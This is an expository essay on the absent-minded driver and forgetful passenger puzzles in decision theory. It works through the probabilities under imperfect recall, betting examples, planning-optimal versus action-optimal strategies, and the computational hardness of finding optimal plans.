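# The Forgetful Passenger: Aumann, Hart and Perry's puzzle about probability and planning under imperfect recall

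## The absent-minded driver and the question left for the passenger

*The Forgetful Passenger* (1997) is a four-page note in decision theory by Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, game theorists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. It concerns a man riding in a car he cannot steer, on a road with two intersections he cannot tell apart. At the start of the road he puts his chance of reaching the far end at 1/4. At an intersection he puts it at 1/3, although he was certain in advance of everything that has happened on the way. The note belongs to a debate about *imperfect recall*, in which a decision maker forgets information he once had or choices he made earlier. The debate began with the case of a driver who can steer, and the passenger's case is hard to understand without it.

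### Forgetting on a road with two exits

Both men travel the same road, which runs from START to a first intersection, X, and then to a second, Y. Exiting at X leads to A, exiting at Y leads to B, and never exiting leads to C. Each man knows this map, but at an intersection he cannot tell which one it is or remember whether he has already passed one.

Game theorists draw such a situation as a tree, with a point for each moment at which somebody must act and a branch for each possible act. They group points that the decision maker cannot tell apart into an *information set*, and X and Y form one. A plan has to prescribe the same behaviour at every point in an information set. "Continue at X and exit at Y" would be ideal for someone who lives at B, but nobody who confuses X with Y can carry it out.

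The distinction between perfect and imperfect recall goes back to the mathematician Harold Kuhn in 1953. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) test for perfect recall by listing, for each decision point, the information sets the decision maker has met and the acts he has taken, in order. He has perfect recall if any two points in the same information set have the same list. The driver fails this test because intersections X and Y are in the same information set but have different lists. The list for X is "at an intersection", while the list for Y is "at an intersection, continued, at an intersection".

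*Absentmindedness* is a narrower condition in which a single route passes through two situations the decision maker cannot tell apart, as the route through X and Y does. Many cases of imperfect recall are not of this kind. Someone who sees how a coin lands and later forgets it has lost information, but has not returned to a situation he takes to be the same as before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still uses essentially the same definitions to study algorithms for large problems of this type, including the testing of AI agents in simulations that the agents cannot distinguish from real use.

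The forgetting need not be a lapse of memory in the everyday sense. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine a driver at the 17th exit of a highway who has a perfect picture of every intersection in his head but still cannot work out that this is the 17th. They also cite Isbell's 1957 interpretation, in which the "decision maker" is an organisation that has to give the same simple instructions to agents acting at different times. They do not allow the driver to keep count with an outside device, such as a mark on the dashboard.

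### The driver's plan

A driver who knows he is absent-minded sits in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. The first exit off the highway leads into a disastrous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, for a payoff of 4. If he passes both exits, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the highway, for a payoff of 1.

Suppose first that he must plan the same act for every intersection. If he plans to exit, he leaves at X and gets 0. If he plans to continue, he ends at the motel and gets 1. Neither plan takes him home, so the best he can do is continue.

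He does better if he can randomize independently at each intersection. Let *p* be the probability that he continues.

| Place reached | Probability | Payoff | Probability at *p* = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (exit at X) | 1 − *p* | 0 | 1/3 |
| B (exit at Y) | *p*(1 − *p*) | 4 | 2/9 |
| C (never exit) | *p*² | 1 | 4/9 |

The expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which simplifies to 4*p* − 3*p*². Its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the expected payoff is 4/3, compared with 5/4 for a fair coin. The rule "continue with probability 2/3" is therefore *planning-optimal*, meaning that it is the best rule for the whole trip as judged at START.

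In most problems, chance does not help a person who only wants the highest expected payoff. It helps the driver because drawing again at each intersection is the only way he can ever continue at X and exit at Y. If he instead tossed one coin in the bar to pick between "always exit" and "always continue", his expected payoff would be between 0 and 1. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following Isbell, that repeated draws never beat the best fixed plan unless the problem involves absentmindedness. If every route passes through an information set at most once, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probabilities used there, so it is highest at one of the ends. The route to C passes through the driver's information set twice, so *p* enters squared and the curve can peak in between.

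### The change of mind at the intersection

So far the driver has not needed an opinion about where he is, because he has been planning at START, where he knows his location. If he wants to review his plan at an intersection, he needs a probability for being at X, because he doesn't know which intersection he has reached.

Piccione and Rubinstein get this probability by counting. In 900 trips with *p* = 2/3, the driver reaches X every time and goes on to Y about 600 times. He is therefore at an intersection about 1,500 times, and about 3/5 of those times he is at X. More generally, there are on average *p* visits to Y for every visit to X, so the probability of being at X is 1/(1 + *p*). This calculation uses the *frequency rule*, which assigns probabilities to X and Y in proportion to how often the driver visits each over many trips. Piccione and Rubinstein call beliefs that obey this rule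 "consistent" with the driver's strategy.

The frequency rule resembles Bayes' formula, the standard method for revising probabilities on new evidence, because it divides the chance of reaching one point by the sum of the chances for all points in the group. But here the sum is 1 + *p*, which can be greater than 1, because a single trip can reach both X and Y. Piccione and Rubinstein warn that the two are similar only in notation. The *Z-consistent rule*, which they also describe as reasonable, keeps the starting probability of each complete route and divides it equally among the indistinguishable points on that route. With *p* = 2/3, it gives X a probability of 2/3, compared with 3/5 under the frequency rule. They adopt the frequency rule without claiming that it is the right one.

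Their charge of inconsistency is simplest when the driver cannot randomise. He has planned to continue, so on every trip he visits X once and Y once, and at an intersection he gives each a probability of 1/2. If he exits now, he gets 0 if this is X and 4 if it is Y, for an expected payoff of 2. If he sticks to his plan he gets 1, so he wants to exit. But a driver who exits whenever he reaches an intersection never gets past X, so he must be at X now, where he ought to continue.

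Economists know of many cases in which people abandon their plans because their tastes change or they get new information. But the driver's tastes are constant, and he was already certain in the bar that he would reach an intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein see two principles in conflict. The first is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not reconsider it unless his preferences or information have changed, which means the driver continues. The second is that he should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs, which means he exits.

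Allowing him to randomise does not remove the conflict. Let α be his probability of being at X. From X, a rule *p* applied at both intersections is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. From Y it is worth *p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 − 3*p*. His expected payoff at an intersection is then

α(4*p* − 3*p*²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3*p*),

and where the best *p* is above zero it equals (7α − 3)/6α. This gives the planned value of 2/3 only if α = 1, that is, only if he is sure that he has not yet passed an intersection. With the frequency rule's α = 3/5, the best *p* is 1/3. By this reckoning the new rule is worth 9/5 and the old one 8/5, so he should switch. Judged from START, however, a driver who used *p* = 1/3 at every intersection would average only 1, against 4/3 for the original plan.

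Fixing the value of α is the step most open to attack. The figure of 3/5 is based on the driver continuing with probability 2/3, but the calculation then has him continue with probability 1/3. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2008), in a draft called *The Absentminded Driver*, treats this as an oversight. The step can be defended on the grounds that the driver's decision now cannot alter whether he has already driven past X, and if he has, he did so under the old rule. But he also assumes that the new rule will govern the next intersection. He must then suppose that he would change his mind now but did not change it earlier, at an intersection that looked just the same.

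Letting the belief vary with the rule does not restore the best plan either. If 1/(1 + *p*) replaces α, the expected payoff at an intersection becomes (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which Schwarz finds to be highest at about *p* = 0.53. Piccione and Rubinstein ask which rule a driver would have no wish to replace, given the beliefs that go with it. The only such rule is to exit with probability 5/9, or *p* = 4/9. From START it is worth 32/27, about 1.19, which is less than the best plan is worth.

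### A question from the associate editor

Aumann, Hart and Perry wrote two papers in response. In the longer one, *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), they call the example "provocative and worth having" but its analysis "questionable", and they deny that there is a paradox. Their main objection is that a driver at one intersection can control only what he does there, not what he does at the other.

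In a footnote on the first page of the passenger note, Aumann and colleagues say it arose from a question by the associate editor handling their driver paper, but they do not say what the question was. *Games and Economic Behavior* received the note on 19 December 1996, the same month they revised the driver paper. Both appeared in a 1997 special issue on imperfect recall. The Dutch national library's contents list places the driver paper on pages 102 to 116 and the note on pages 117 to 120, directly before a closing response from Piccione and Rubinstein.

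In that response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein sort most of the replies by two questions: whether the driver makes a plan before he sets out, and whether he can control in advance what he will do later. The passenger does not fit this scheme, and they discuss the note separately, together with Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern's *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness* (1997). That paper is about how the driver values a strategy he does not consider changing. Suppose he keeps to *p* = 2/3 throughout. In the bar the trip is worth 4/3 to him, and he would regard 4/3 as a fair price for calling it off. At an intersection, under the frequency rule, the same trip is worth 8/5, and he would refuse the offer. Grove and Halpern reply that the value of a game from the middle of play is not well defined in such cases without further assumptions, and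 that under some reasonable ones the inconsistency does not arise.

The passenger's case isolates this second puzzle. Aumann and colleagues keep the road and the confusion between X and Y, but the passenger has no control over the car, which exits at each intersection with probability 1/2 and otherwise continues. The driver's reasoning was circular because he needed his probability of being at X to decide how to drive, and that probability depended on how he drove. The passenger is given the exit probability, so he can work out how likely he is to be at X before he has to choose anything.

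In their original article, Piccione and Rubinstein suggested that the ordinary theory of expected payoff might not apply to the driver. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version of that theory, the possible states of the world must be independent of what the agent does, but whether the driver is at the second intersection depends on what he did at the first. This objection does not apply to the passenger, because his position depends on nothing he does. Nor can a critic object that the passenger exaggerates his control over the next intersection, since he has no control over either intersection.

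The question about the driver is whether he should follow the plan he made at START when he reaches an intersection. For the passenger, Aumann and colleagues instead compare what he should do at START itself with what he should do at an intersection. He therefore needs a decision to make in both places. He cannot steer, but he can bet on where the car will end up.

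## How the passenger's probability and bets change

The passenger's car is as likely to exit as to continue at each intersection, so half of all trips end at A, a quarter at B and a quarter at C. At START, he therefore gives C a probability of 1/4.

### From 1/4 to 1/3

At an intersection, the chance of reaching C depends on which intersection it is. From X the car has two exits to get past, so the chance is still 1/4. From Y it has only one, and the chance is 1/2. The car reaches X on every trip and Y on half of them, so by the frequency rule the passenger gives X a probability of 2/3 and Y a probability of 1/3. His probability for C is then

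2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

A count over 400 trips shows where the increase comes from.

| Trip ends at | Trips | Intersections reached per trip | Visits to intersections | Share of trips | Share of visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1 | 200 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| B | 100 | 2 | 200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| C | 100 | 2 | 200 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The passenger reaches one intersection on a trip to A and two on a trip to B or C. When he weighs the possibilities by visits instead of by trips, A becomes less probable relative to B and C.

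Aumann and colleagues call this an apparent paradox because the passenger gets no signal between START and X, and he was certain at START that he would reach X. New evidence can change a probability, but someone who remembers everything cannot be sure in advance that it will raise his probability, because he would then already have reason to raise it. The passenger is sure at START that he will assign C a probability of 1/3 when he reaches an intersection, yet the right probability at START is 1/4.

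The passenger learns nothing on the way to X, but he no longer knows where he is, as he did at START. If he then saw a sign marked "X", his probability would return to 1/4, and if he saw one marked "Y", it would rise to 1/2. Without a sign, he has to average the two.

### A ticket at three points

Aumann and colleagues express the change as a bet. At START, X and Y, someone offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches C and nothing otherwise. They assume that every dollar matters equally to him, so he cares only about his average winnings. At START the ticket is worth $25, so buying it would lose him $5 on average. At an intersection he values it at $33⅓, so he expects to gain $3⅓ on average. He therefore refuses the ticket at START and accepts it at X, even though he is certain to get from START to X.

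The passenger turns down the ticket at START, even though he knows he will buy it at X for the same price. Aumann and colleagues explain that being at START is like being at X for sure. A ticket bought at either place has a 1/4 chance of winning and loses $5 on average. He buys at X only because, as far as he knows, he may be at Y, where the ticket is worth $50.

They then work out what he earns over a whole trip if he follows the rule "at an intersection, buy a ticket".

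| Trip ends at | Probability | Tickets | Cost | Prizes | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1 | $30 | $0 | −$30 |
| B | 1/4 | 2 | $60 | $0 | −$60 |
| C | 1/4 | 2 | $60 | $200 | +$140 |

The average is −$15 − $15 + $35, or +$5 a trip. The passenger buys a ticket at X on every trip and loses an average of $5 on it. A ticket bought at Y gains an average of $20, but he gets there on only half his trips, so those tickets add $10 a trip. The total of $5 a trip agrees with the $3⅓ he expects to gain at an intersection, since he buys an average of one and a half tickets per trip.

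He would do better still to buy only at Y, but he cannot carry out that rule, for the same reason that the driver cannot plan to continue at X and exit at Y. He has to accept a bad ticket at X to get the good one at Y. Buying at START as well would add a second bad ticket without adding a good one, so he would lose another $5 a trip and only break even. In a footnote, Aumann and colleagues explain that one wants as few tickets as possible at X and as many as possible at Y.

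None of this requires him to abandon a plan. If someone asked him at START whether to buy at the intersections, he would say yes, because that rule is worth $5 a trip. He turns down a purchase at START, but that is a different act, and Aumann and colleagues see no reason why the two decisions should match.

### The fair price

A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection collects $200 on a quarter of his trips, or $50 a trip on average. He buys an average of one and a half tickets per trip, so he breaks even if each costs $33⅓.

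Aumann and colleagues use this price to check the probability of being at X, which they had already found to be 2/3 by comparing how often the car passes each intersection. They argue that a ticket that is fair over the whole trip is still fair when the passenger evaluates it at an intersection. If *q* is his probability of being at X, the ticket is worth 25*q* + 50(1 − *q*) to him there. This equals $33⅓ only if *q* = 2/3.

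The second route, however, depends on the terms of the bet. Halpern (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, discusses a sleeper whom experimenters wake once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. A drug makes her forget each waking. If she wins a dollar every time she names the right side of the coin, she should say "tails" even if she considers heads and tails equally likely, because tails lets her win twice. If she can win only one dollar per experiment, split between the two wakings when the coin lands tails, she has no reason to prefer either answer. The passenger's tickets resemble the first bet, since a trip to C brings him two prizes. If he could hold only one ticket per trip, however many times he said yes, its fair price would be $25, which matches a probability of 1/4 for C.

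The same difficulty arises with a ticket bought at START, a case that Aumann and colleagues do not consider. If the passenger always buys one there for $30, he spends $12,000 over 400 trips and wins $10,000. Yet when he finds the ticket in his pocket at an intersection, he puts C at 1/3, so the ticket seems to be worth $33⅓, more than he paid. On a third of the occasions when he looks at a ticket at an intersection, it is a winning one, but he looks at each winning ticket twice and it pays only once. So 1/3 gives the right price for tickets that he can buy again at each visit, but not for a single ticket that covers the whole trip.

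### Forgetting without absentmindedness

In the note's second example, the passenger forgets but is not absentminded. At START, his probability for C is 1/3. He is certain to reach one of two information sets, and at either one his probability for C is 1/2. A $100 prize at C is worth $33⅓ to him at START and $50 at each information set.

Three equally likely routes are enough to produce these numbers, though this is a reconstruction and the diagram in the note may differ in its details. The first route crosses a bridge and ends somewhere other than C. The second goes through a tunnel and also ends elsewhere. The third crosses the bridge, then goes through the tunnel, and ends at C. The passenger can tell a bridge from a tunnel, but in the tunnel he cannot remember whether he has crossed the bridge.

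Two of the three routes cross the bridge, and one of those two leads to C, so the passenger's probability for C at the bridge is 1/2. The same is true in the tunnel. The fair ticket prices match his probabilities. Over three trips, one on each route, a passenger who buys at START gets three tickets and one $100 prize, so the fair price is $33⅓. If he buys only at the bridge, he gets two tickets and one prize, so the fair price is $50. The fair price is also $50 if he buys only in the tunnel.

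At the bridge, his probability for C rises from 1/3 to 1/2 through ordinary learning, because he can rule out the route that uses only the tunnel. In the tunnel, it is 1/2 only because he has forgotten whether he crossed the bridge. If he remembered, he would know in the tunnel whether C was certain or impossible. His probability on first reaching a landmark would then be 1/2 on two routes and 0 on the third, for an average of 1/3, so he could not be sure beforehand that it would rise. Forgetting changes the 0 to 1/2, so his probability rises on every route.

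This example is harder to dispute than the first because it does not depend on the frequency rule. Piccione and Rubinstein note that, without absentmindedness, the frequency rule is equivalent to Bayes' formula and the Z-consistent rule gives the same beliefs. The objection to counting the same trip twice does not apply here, since each trip counts at most once at the bridge and at most once in the tunnel.

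### The value of the driver's trip

The rise that Grove and Halpern found in the value of the driver's fixed plan, from 4/3 at START to 8/5 at an intersection, has the same source. From Y he has a 1/3 chance of getting home and a 2/3 chance of ending at the motel, so the rest of the trip is worth 2 from there. Weighting X and Y by the frequency rule gives

3/5 × 4/3 + 2/5 × 2 = 8/5.

As with the passenger, the short trips are less probable at an intersection than at START. The probability of ending at A, where the payoff is 0, falls from 1/3 to 1/5.

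At an intersection, the driver would refuse the offer of 4/3 to call off the trip. This offer differs from the passenger's tickets because accepting it ends the trip. A driver who accepts at every intersection always stops at X and gets 4/3. A driver who refuses at every intersection also averages 4/3, so the two rules are equally good at START. But the driver who refuses sometimes reaches Y, where the remaining trip is worth 2, so accepting 4/3 there would be a mistake. Since he cannot tell X from Y, he has good reason to refuse at both.

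Piccione and Rubinstein report that Grove and Halpern compare two ways for the driver to assign probabilities, and the change in value also depends on which he uses. If every complete route keeps its starting probability, the trip is still worth 4/3 when he reaches an intersection. The value changes only if he weights each route by the number of intersections he meets on it. Grove and Halpern hold that the assumptions needed to support this second calculation also remove the appearance of paradox.

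Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the passenger note repeats Grove and Halpern's point and shows that it holds for imperfect recall in general. Their remark is fair about the change in probability, and the note's second example extends the point to the general case. But they don't mention the question that takes up most of the note, which is why the passenger should refuse at START a ticket he is sure to buy at X.

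Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, credits Itzhak Gilboa with a "very clear" resolution of the paradox that Grove and Halpern noted. Gilboa treats the driver as two agents, each equally likely to act first. The passenger's case seems much less strange if two observers likewise take turns watching the road. A coin toss decides which of them is awake at X, and the other wakes only if the car reaches Y. Each observer wakes on 3/4 of trips and sleeps through the rest, so he learns something by waking. Both wake on every trip to C, and those make up 1/4 of all trips, so an observer who wakes should assign C a probability of (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3.

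The passenger cannot sleep through the trip, and he learns nothing new by arriving at an intersection. Gilboa's answer applies to him only if it makes sense to divide one forgetful person into two. Piccione and Rubinstein find it hard to believe that anybody would think about the driver's situation that way.

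## Whether the best plan is also the best action

The passenger's best plan is to buy a ticket at every intersection, and at each intersection he wants to buy one. Aumann and colleagues call this agreement between plan and action "a general phenomenon" and cite their driver paper for the argument. The driver is a harder case, because Piccione and Rubinstein calculated that he would abandon his best plan on the road. Whether he does depends on what he thinks he is choosing when he reaches an intersection.

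### One act at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry hold that the driver chooses only what to do at the intersection where he is. He knows that the same reasoning will lead him to the same rule at the other intersection, but his choice here does not cause this. A rule is *action-optimal* if, when the driver uses it at the other intersection, no other rule would do better at this one.

Let *b* be his probability of continuing now, and *c* his probability of continuing at the other intersection. By the frequency rule, he is at X with probability 1/(1 + *c*) and at Y with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). If he is at X, exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 4 − 3*c*. If he is at Y, exiting is worth 4 and continuing is worth 1, so his choice of *b* is worth 4 − 3*b*. His expected payoff is

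[*b*(4 − 3*c*) + *c*(4 − 3*b*)]/(1 + *c*) = (4*b* + 4*c* − 6*bc*)/(1 + *c*).

| Probability *c* of continuing at the other intersection | Exit now | Continue now | Better act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 1/2 | 4/3 | 2 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 8/5 | 8/5 | Neither |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Exit |

When *c* is below 2/3, he wants to continue for certain, and when it is above 2/3, he wants to exit for certain. Neither can be his rule at both intersections, because they look the same to him and *b* must equal *c*. He is willing to set *b* equal to *c* only when *c* = 2/3, so the only action-optimal rule is the planning-optimal one.

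This supports 2/3 only rather weakly. When *c* is 2/3, every value of *b* is worth 8/5, so the driver has no reason to depart from 2/3, but also no reason to prefer it to exiting at once. Game theorists accept this in ordinary games, where a player who randomises in equilibrium is usually indifferent among the actions he might take.

### Why the two tests agree

The match at 2/3 is not a coincidence of the driver's payoffs. Suppose he uses *p* everywhere and considers raising it very slightly. At X, which he reaches on every trip, continuing is better than exiting by 4 − 3*p*. At Y, which he reaches on a share *p* of trips, it is worse by 3. For each unit of added probability, his average payoff per trip therefore changes by

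(4 − 3*p*) − 3*p* = 4 − 6*p*,

which is the slope of the plan's value, 4*p* − 3*p*². (Raising *p* at both intersections also has a joint effect, but this is negligible when the change is small.) Dividing the slope by 1 + *p*, the average number of intersections per trip, gives the average gain from continuing instead of exiting at a single intersection. In general,

slope of the plan's value = expected number of visits × expected gain from changing one act.

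The slope is zero at the top of the curve, so the gain from changing one act is also zero. If the best plan is to continue for certain, the slope there cannot be negative, so exiting once cannot help.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove the general result in their original article. They suppose that, under the best plan, some act would do better at an information set than an act the plan uses there. Moving a little probability from the worse act to the better one, everywhere in the set, would then raise the plan's value. But the plan is already the best, so there can be no such act. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) also contains the equation between slopes and single acts, for any number of information sets and acts.

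The argument depends on the frequency rule, because each intersection is weighted in the slope by how often the driver reaches it. Under the rival Z-consistent rule, a driver with *p* = 2/3 assigns probability 2/3 to being at X, so continuing is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, while exiting is worth 1/3 × 4 = 4/3. He would want to continue for certain, so the best plan would fail the test.

The passenger's calculation is simpler because the cost and prize of one ticket do not depend on whether he holds another, so he can judge each purchase separately. If he buys at each intersection with probability *s*, his expected gain is 5*s* dollars a trip, which rises in a straight line with *s*. The 5 is the average of one and a half visits per trip times the $3⅓ he expects to gain from each ticket. Aumann and colleagues add in a footnote that buying at the current intersection is "strictly dominant",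 meaning that it is better whatever he does at the other.

### A single prize

This makes the passenger an easy case. He would buy even if he thought his choice settled what he did at both intersections, because buying at both is worth more than buying at neither. A test of the disputed assumption needs tickets whose values affect each other. In a variant new to this report, the passenger can still buy a $30 ticket at each intersection, but C now pays $100 once, however many tickets he holds.

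Always buying loses him $30 on a trip to A and $60 on a trip to B, and gains him $40 on a trip to C. His average is −$15 − $15 + $10, or −$20. Never buying gives him 0. If he buys with probability *s* at each intersection, he spends an average of 45*s* dollars. On a trip to C he holds at least one ticket with probability 1 − (1 − *s*)², so his average prize is 25(2*s* − *s*²) dollars. His net result is

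5*s* − 25*s*²,

which is highest at *s* = 0.1, where he gains 25 cents a trip.

Now put him at an intersection and let *t* be his probability of buying at the other one. One more ticket wins him $100 only if the car reaches C and he has no ticket from the other intersection, so he expects to gain

100 × 1/3 × (1 − *t*) − 30 = (10 − 100*t*)/3 dollars.

This is zero at *t* = 0.1, as the theorem requires. Multiplying it by one and a half visits gives 5 − 50*t*, the slope of the plan's value at *s* = *t*.

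Piccione and Rubinstein's original way of reasoning gives a different result. Suppose the passenger has been following *s* = 0.1 and thinks he can now adopt a new rule for this intersection and any later one. At X, the new rule is worth 5*s* − 25*s*². At Y, he already holds a ticket with probability 0.1, so the new rule is worth 50 × 0.9*s* − 30*s*, or 15*s*. Weighting these by 2/3 and 1/3 gives (25*s* − 50*s*²)/3, which is highest at *s* = 0.25. Yet a passenger who bought with probability 0.25 at every intersection would lose about 31 cents a trip.

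The passenger therefore changes his mind as the driver did, even though he cannot steer. The conflict comes from letting the decision-maker control the next intersection as well as this one. It cannot come from the circular link between the driver's beliefs and his choices, because the passenger's chance of being at X is 2/3 whatever he buys.

### What a person at an intersection controls

Piccione and Rubinstein accept the theorem, which is their own. They call the condition "modified multiself consistency", because it treats the driver at each intersection as a separate self who takes the other's behaviour as given, and they thank Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson for discussions that helped shape it. In their closing response, they call the assumptions behind it "possible and even plausible", but they reject the claim that a rational driver must reason this way.

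Aumann and colleagues had objected that only a "mysterious psychic process" could let the driver control an intersection where he is not. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that a driver who departs from his rule now must believe that he is doing so only once, and that this is no evidence of what he will do later in identical circumstances. They ask what mysterious process assures him of that. The question has force because Aumann and colleagues themselves insist that the same reasoning applies at both intersections. If the driver finds a good argument for exiting at one, he can hardly expect to reject it at the next.

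Controlling one's later acts need not be strange, either. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine an officer who can see a battlefield but cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery officer. He can still tell him whether to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember what he decided after reading it.

Piccione and Rubinstein also offer a test. Suppose a computer program works out the rational rule for the driver, and he runs it at each intersection. Before the program acts, he must type Y to carry out its rule, or N to erase it and install another program that continues with some fixed probability from then on. If the original program continues with probability 2/3, and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier intersection, some replacements give him a higher expected payoff, even though one would expect a rational driver to type Y whatever the replacement is.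 If the replacement continues with probability 1/3, for instance, his expected payoff is 9/5 from typing N and 8/5 from typing Y. Only if the original program continues with probability 4/9 will he type Y whatever the replacement is, and Piccione and Rubinstein admit that it is easy to devise another test which that program fails.

The N key also gives the driver a new act, beyond testing the old rule. If he can also randomise over what he types, and types N with probability *n*, his average payoff per trip is 4/3 + *n*/3 − 2*n*²/3. This is highest at *n* = 1/4, where it is 11/8, slightly more than the original 4/3. Typing N only at Y makes him more likely to continue at X than at Y, which is what he wants. Always typing Y is therefore no longer his best plan, and his wish to type N agrees with the plan for the enlarged problem. The test does not refute the theorem, but it does support Piccione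 and Rubinstein's broader complaint that a tree with its information sets leaves open what the driver can decide at an intersection and how long the decision lasts.

Plan and action can also agree without holding the other act fixed. Tewolde and colleagues consider a driver who expects any change of rule to apply at every visit to the same information set, past and future. If he also keeps the starting probabilities of complete routes, instead of weighting them by visits, the best plan is again the best action. Since every route passes through X, he maximises 4*p* − 3*p*², as he did in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein list three further replies, by Pierpaolo Battigalli, Halpern and Gilboa, that also arrive at 2/3 but justify it with different assumptions about planning and control.

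### The case for 0.53

Some philosophers reject 2/3 as the answer once the driver is on the road. Their figure is about 0.53, which Schwarz also found by letting the driver's beliefs vary with his rule. They argue that the driver learns something on the way. They divide the trip into two periods. In the first he reaches X, and in the second he is either at Y or already on the road to A. There are then six possibilities, one for each combination of period and destination. Seeing an intersection rules out the second period of a trip to A. If the driver had treated the two periods as equally likely on every route, Bayes' formula now halves the weight of A relative to B and C. This gives the same expected payoff that Schwarz maximised, which peaks at *p* = √(7/3) − 1.

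The first of this argument's two assumptions is that the driver should divide each trip into equal periods, including time he spends off the highway. This gives X the same probability as the frequency rule does. A betting argument supports these beliefs. If he held any others, someone could offer him one bet before he leaves and another at every intersection, and he would accept them all and lose money wherever he ended up. But Aumann and colleagues use the same beliefs, so the betting argument can't be used to choose between 0.53 and 2/3.

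The second assumption is that one choice of *p* governs the whole trip and that the driver should maximise his average payoff under the revised beliefs. The answers differ because of this assumption, which is the weaker one. The average counts a trip twice if it reaches Y, although the driver collects only one payoff. Over many trips, a driver who uses 0.53 earns about 1.28 a trip, while one who uses 2/3 earns about 1.33. Defenders of 0.53 accept that 2/3 is better for a driver who must fix his rule at START, but hold that a driver who is free to choose on the road has different evidence and should choose differently. Their position is consistent, but a driver who follows it knows that he will earn less on average.

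### Where agreement stops

The theorem runs in one direction only. If the driver can randomise, every planning-optimal rule is action-optimal, but an action-optimal rule may be a poor plan. Aumann and colleagues give an example of their own, which the pseudonymous writer dadadarren (2021), in *Absent-Minded Driver and Self-Locating Probabilities*, discusses on the forum LessWrong. The road has three indistinguishable intersections, whose exits pay 7, 0 and 22 in order, and never exiting pays 2. The value of a plan is

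7 − 7*p* + 22*p*² − 20*p*³.

| Probability of continuing | Value at START | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | Highest point |
| 7/30 | about 6.31 | Bottom of a dip |
| 1/2 | 6.5 | Top of a lower hill |

All three rules are action-optimal. The slope is zero at 7/30 and at 1/2, and it is negative at 0, so a driver who always exits has no reason to continue. The rule of 7/30 is action-optimal even though it is worse than any plan close to it, because the driver can gain only by changing his behaviour at several intersections at once.

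A driver at an intersection might even prefer the 1/2 rule to the best plan. Under that rule, he gives the three intersections probabilities of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 and values the trip at 50/7, or about 7.14, compared with 7 under the best plan. According to dadadarren, Aumann and colleagues reply that he cannot choose among action-optimal rules at an intersection, because he would have to coordinate with himself at the others, and an absent-minded driver can coordinate only at START. dadadarren finds this ad hoc, since separate people with a common interest could well settle on the rule with the highest payoff. He adds that if the driver must always return to the best plan, his probabilities at the intersection do not affect the choice.

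The second objection is better. Like the driver's 8/5, 50/7 gives extra weight to long trips, so it is no reason to prefer 1/2 to a rule that earns more per trip. But the driver then needs the value at START to choose a rule. He can use action-optimality to confirm that he has no reason to deviate from the best plan, but not to find out which plan is best.

The theorem also depends on randomisation. A driver who must either always exit or always continue does best by planning to continue, but Aumann and colleagues acknowledge that he has no action-optimal choice. Whichever rule he adopts, he has a reason to do the opposite, and he cannot make the small changes in probability that the proof requires. Aumann and colleagues suggest that this case is not particularly interesting, but Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox arises there in full. They argue that rationality concerns choice from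 a given set of alternatives, which may not include randomising. The passenger in the single-prize variant has the same problem. If he cannot randomise, his best plan is never to buy a ticket, yet at an intersection he expects to gain $3⅓ from buying one.

The theorem also requires each decision point to belong to exactly one information set. Confusion is then mutual, so if the driver at Y thinks he may be at X, the driver at X thinks he may be at Y. Piccione and Rubinstein mention someone whose confusion is not mutual, because he would recognise the first intersection on reaching it but at the second could not tell which one he had reached. Board (2003), in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, drops the condition and constructs a case in which a planning-optimal strategy is not action-optimal. He also shows that an agent with more information may do worse than one with less. The theorem still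 holds for the driver and the passenger, whose confusion is mutual, but Board's counterexample limits how far it can be generalised.

### Finding the best plan

A line of algebra gives the driver's best plan. In larger problems, the best plan may be too hard to compute, and action-optimal rules are then useful substitutes. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in time that grows only moderately with the size of the tree. Tewolde and colleagues show that the task is NP-hard under imperfect recall, so no efficient method can solve every case unless P = NP. The task remains NP-hard for trees with a single information set, and also for trees without absentmindedness.

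The three-exit road is a small example of the difficulty. A plan's value is a polynomial in the probabilities the agent uses, and a polynomial can have many local maxima. Tewolde and colleagues prove that action-optimal strategies are exactly the points that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum. Gradient ascent can therefore be used to look for them, though finding one to very high precision is also hard in general.

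In a 2026 paper, Tewolde and colleagues tested eight algorithms on 61 problems, some with millions of decision points. Gurobi, a commercial program that guarantees the best plan if it finishes, finished on only 28% of them. Gradient descent, which climbs the slope in steps, converged on 72%. A form of regret matching, which favours acts that would have done better so far, converged on 90% and usually found strategies at least as good. On the problems the paper lists where Gurobi finished, the simpler methods also found the best plan.

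Gradient descent and regret matching do not always reach the best plan. On a random problem with about 42,000 points, regret matching typically settled at a strategy worth 0.65, while Gurobi found one worth 0.69 before running out of time. Tewolde and colleagues also construct a problem in which both methods stop at an action-optimal strategy that is arbitrarily worse than the best plan.

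## What the tickets show about belief, and the updateless reading

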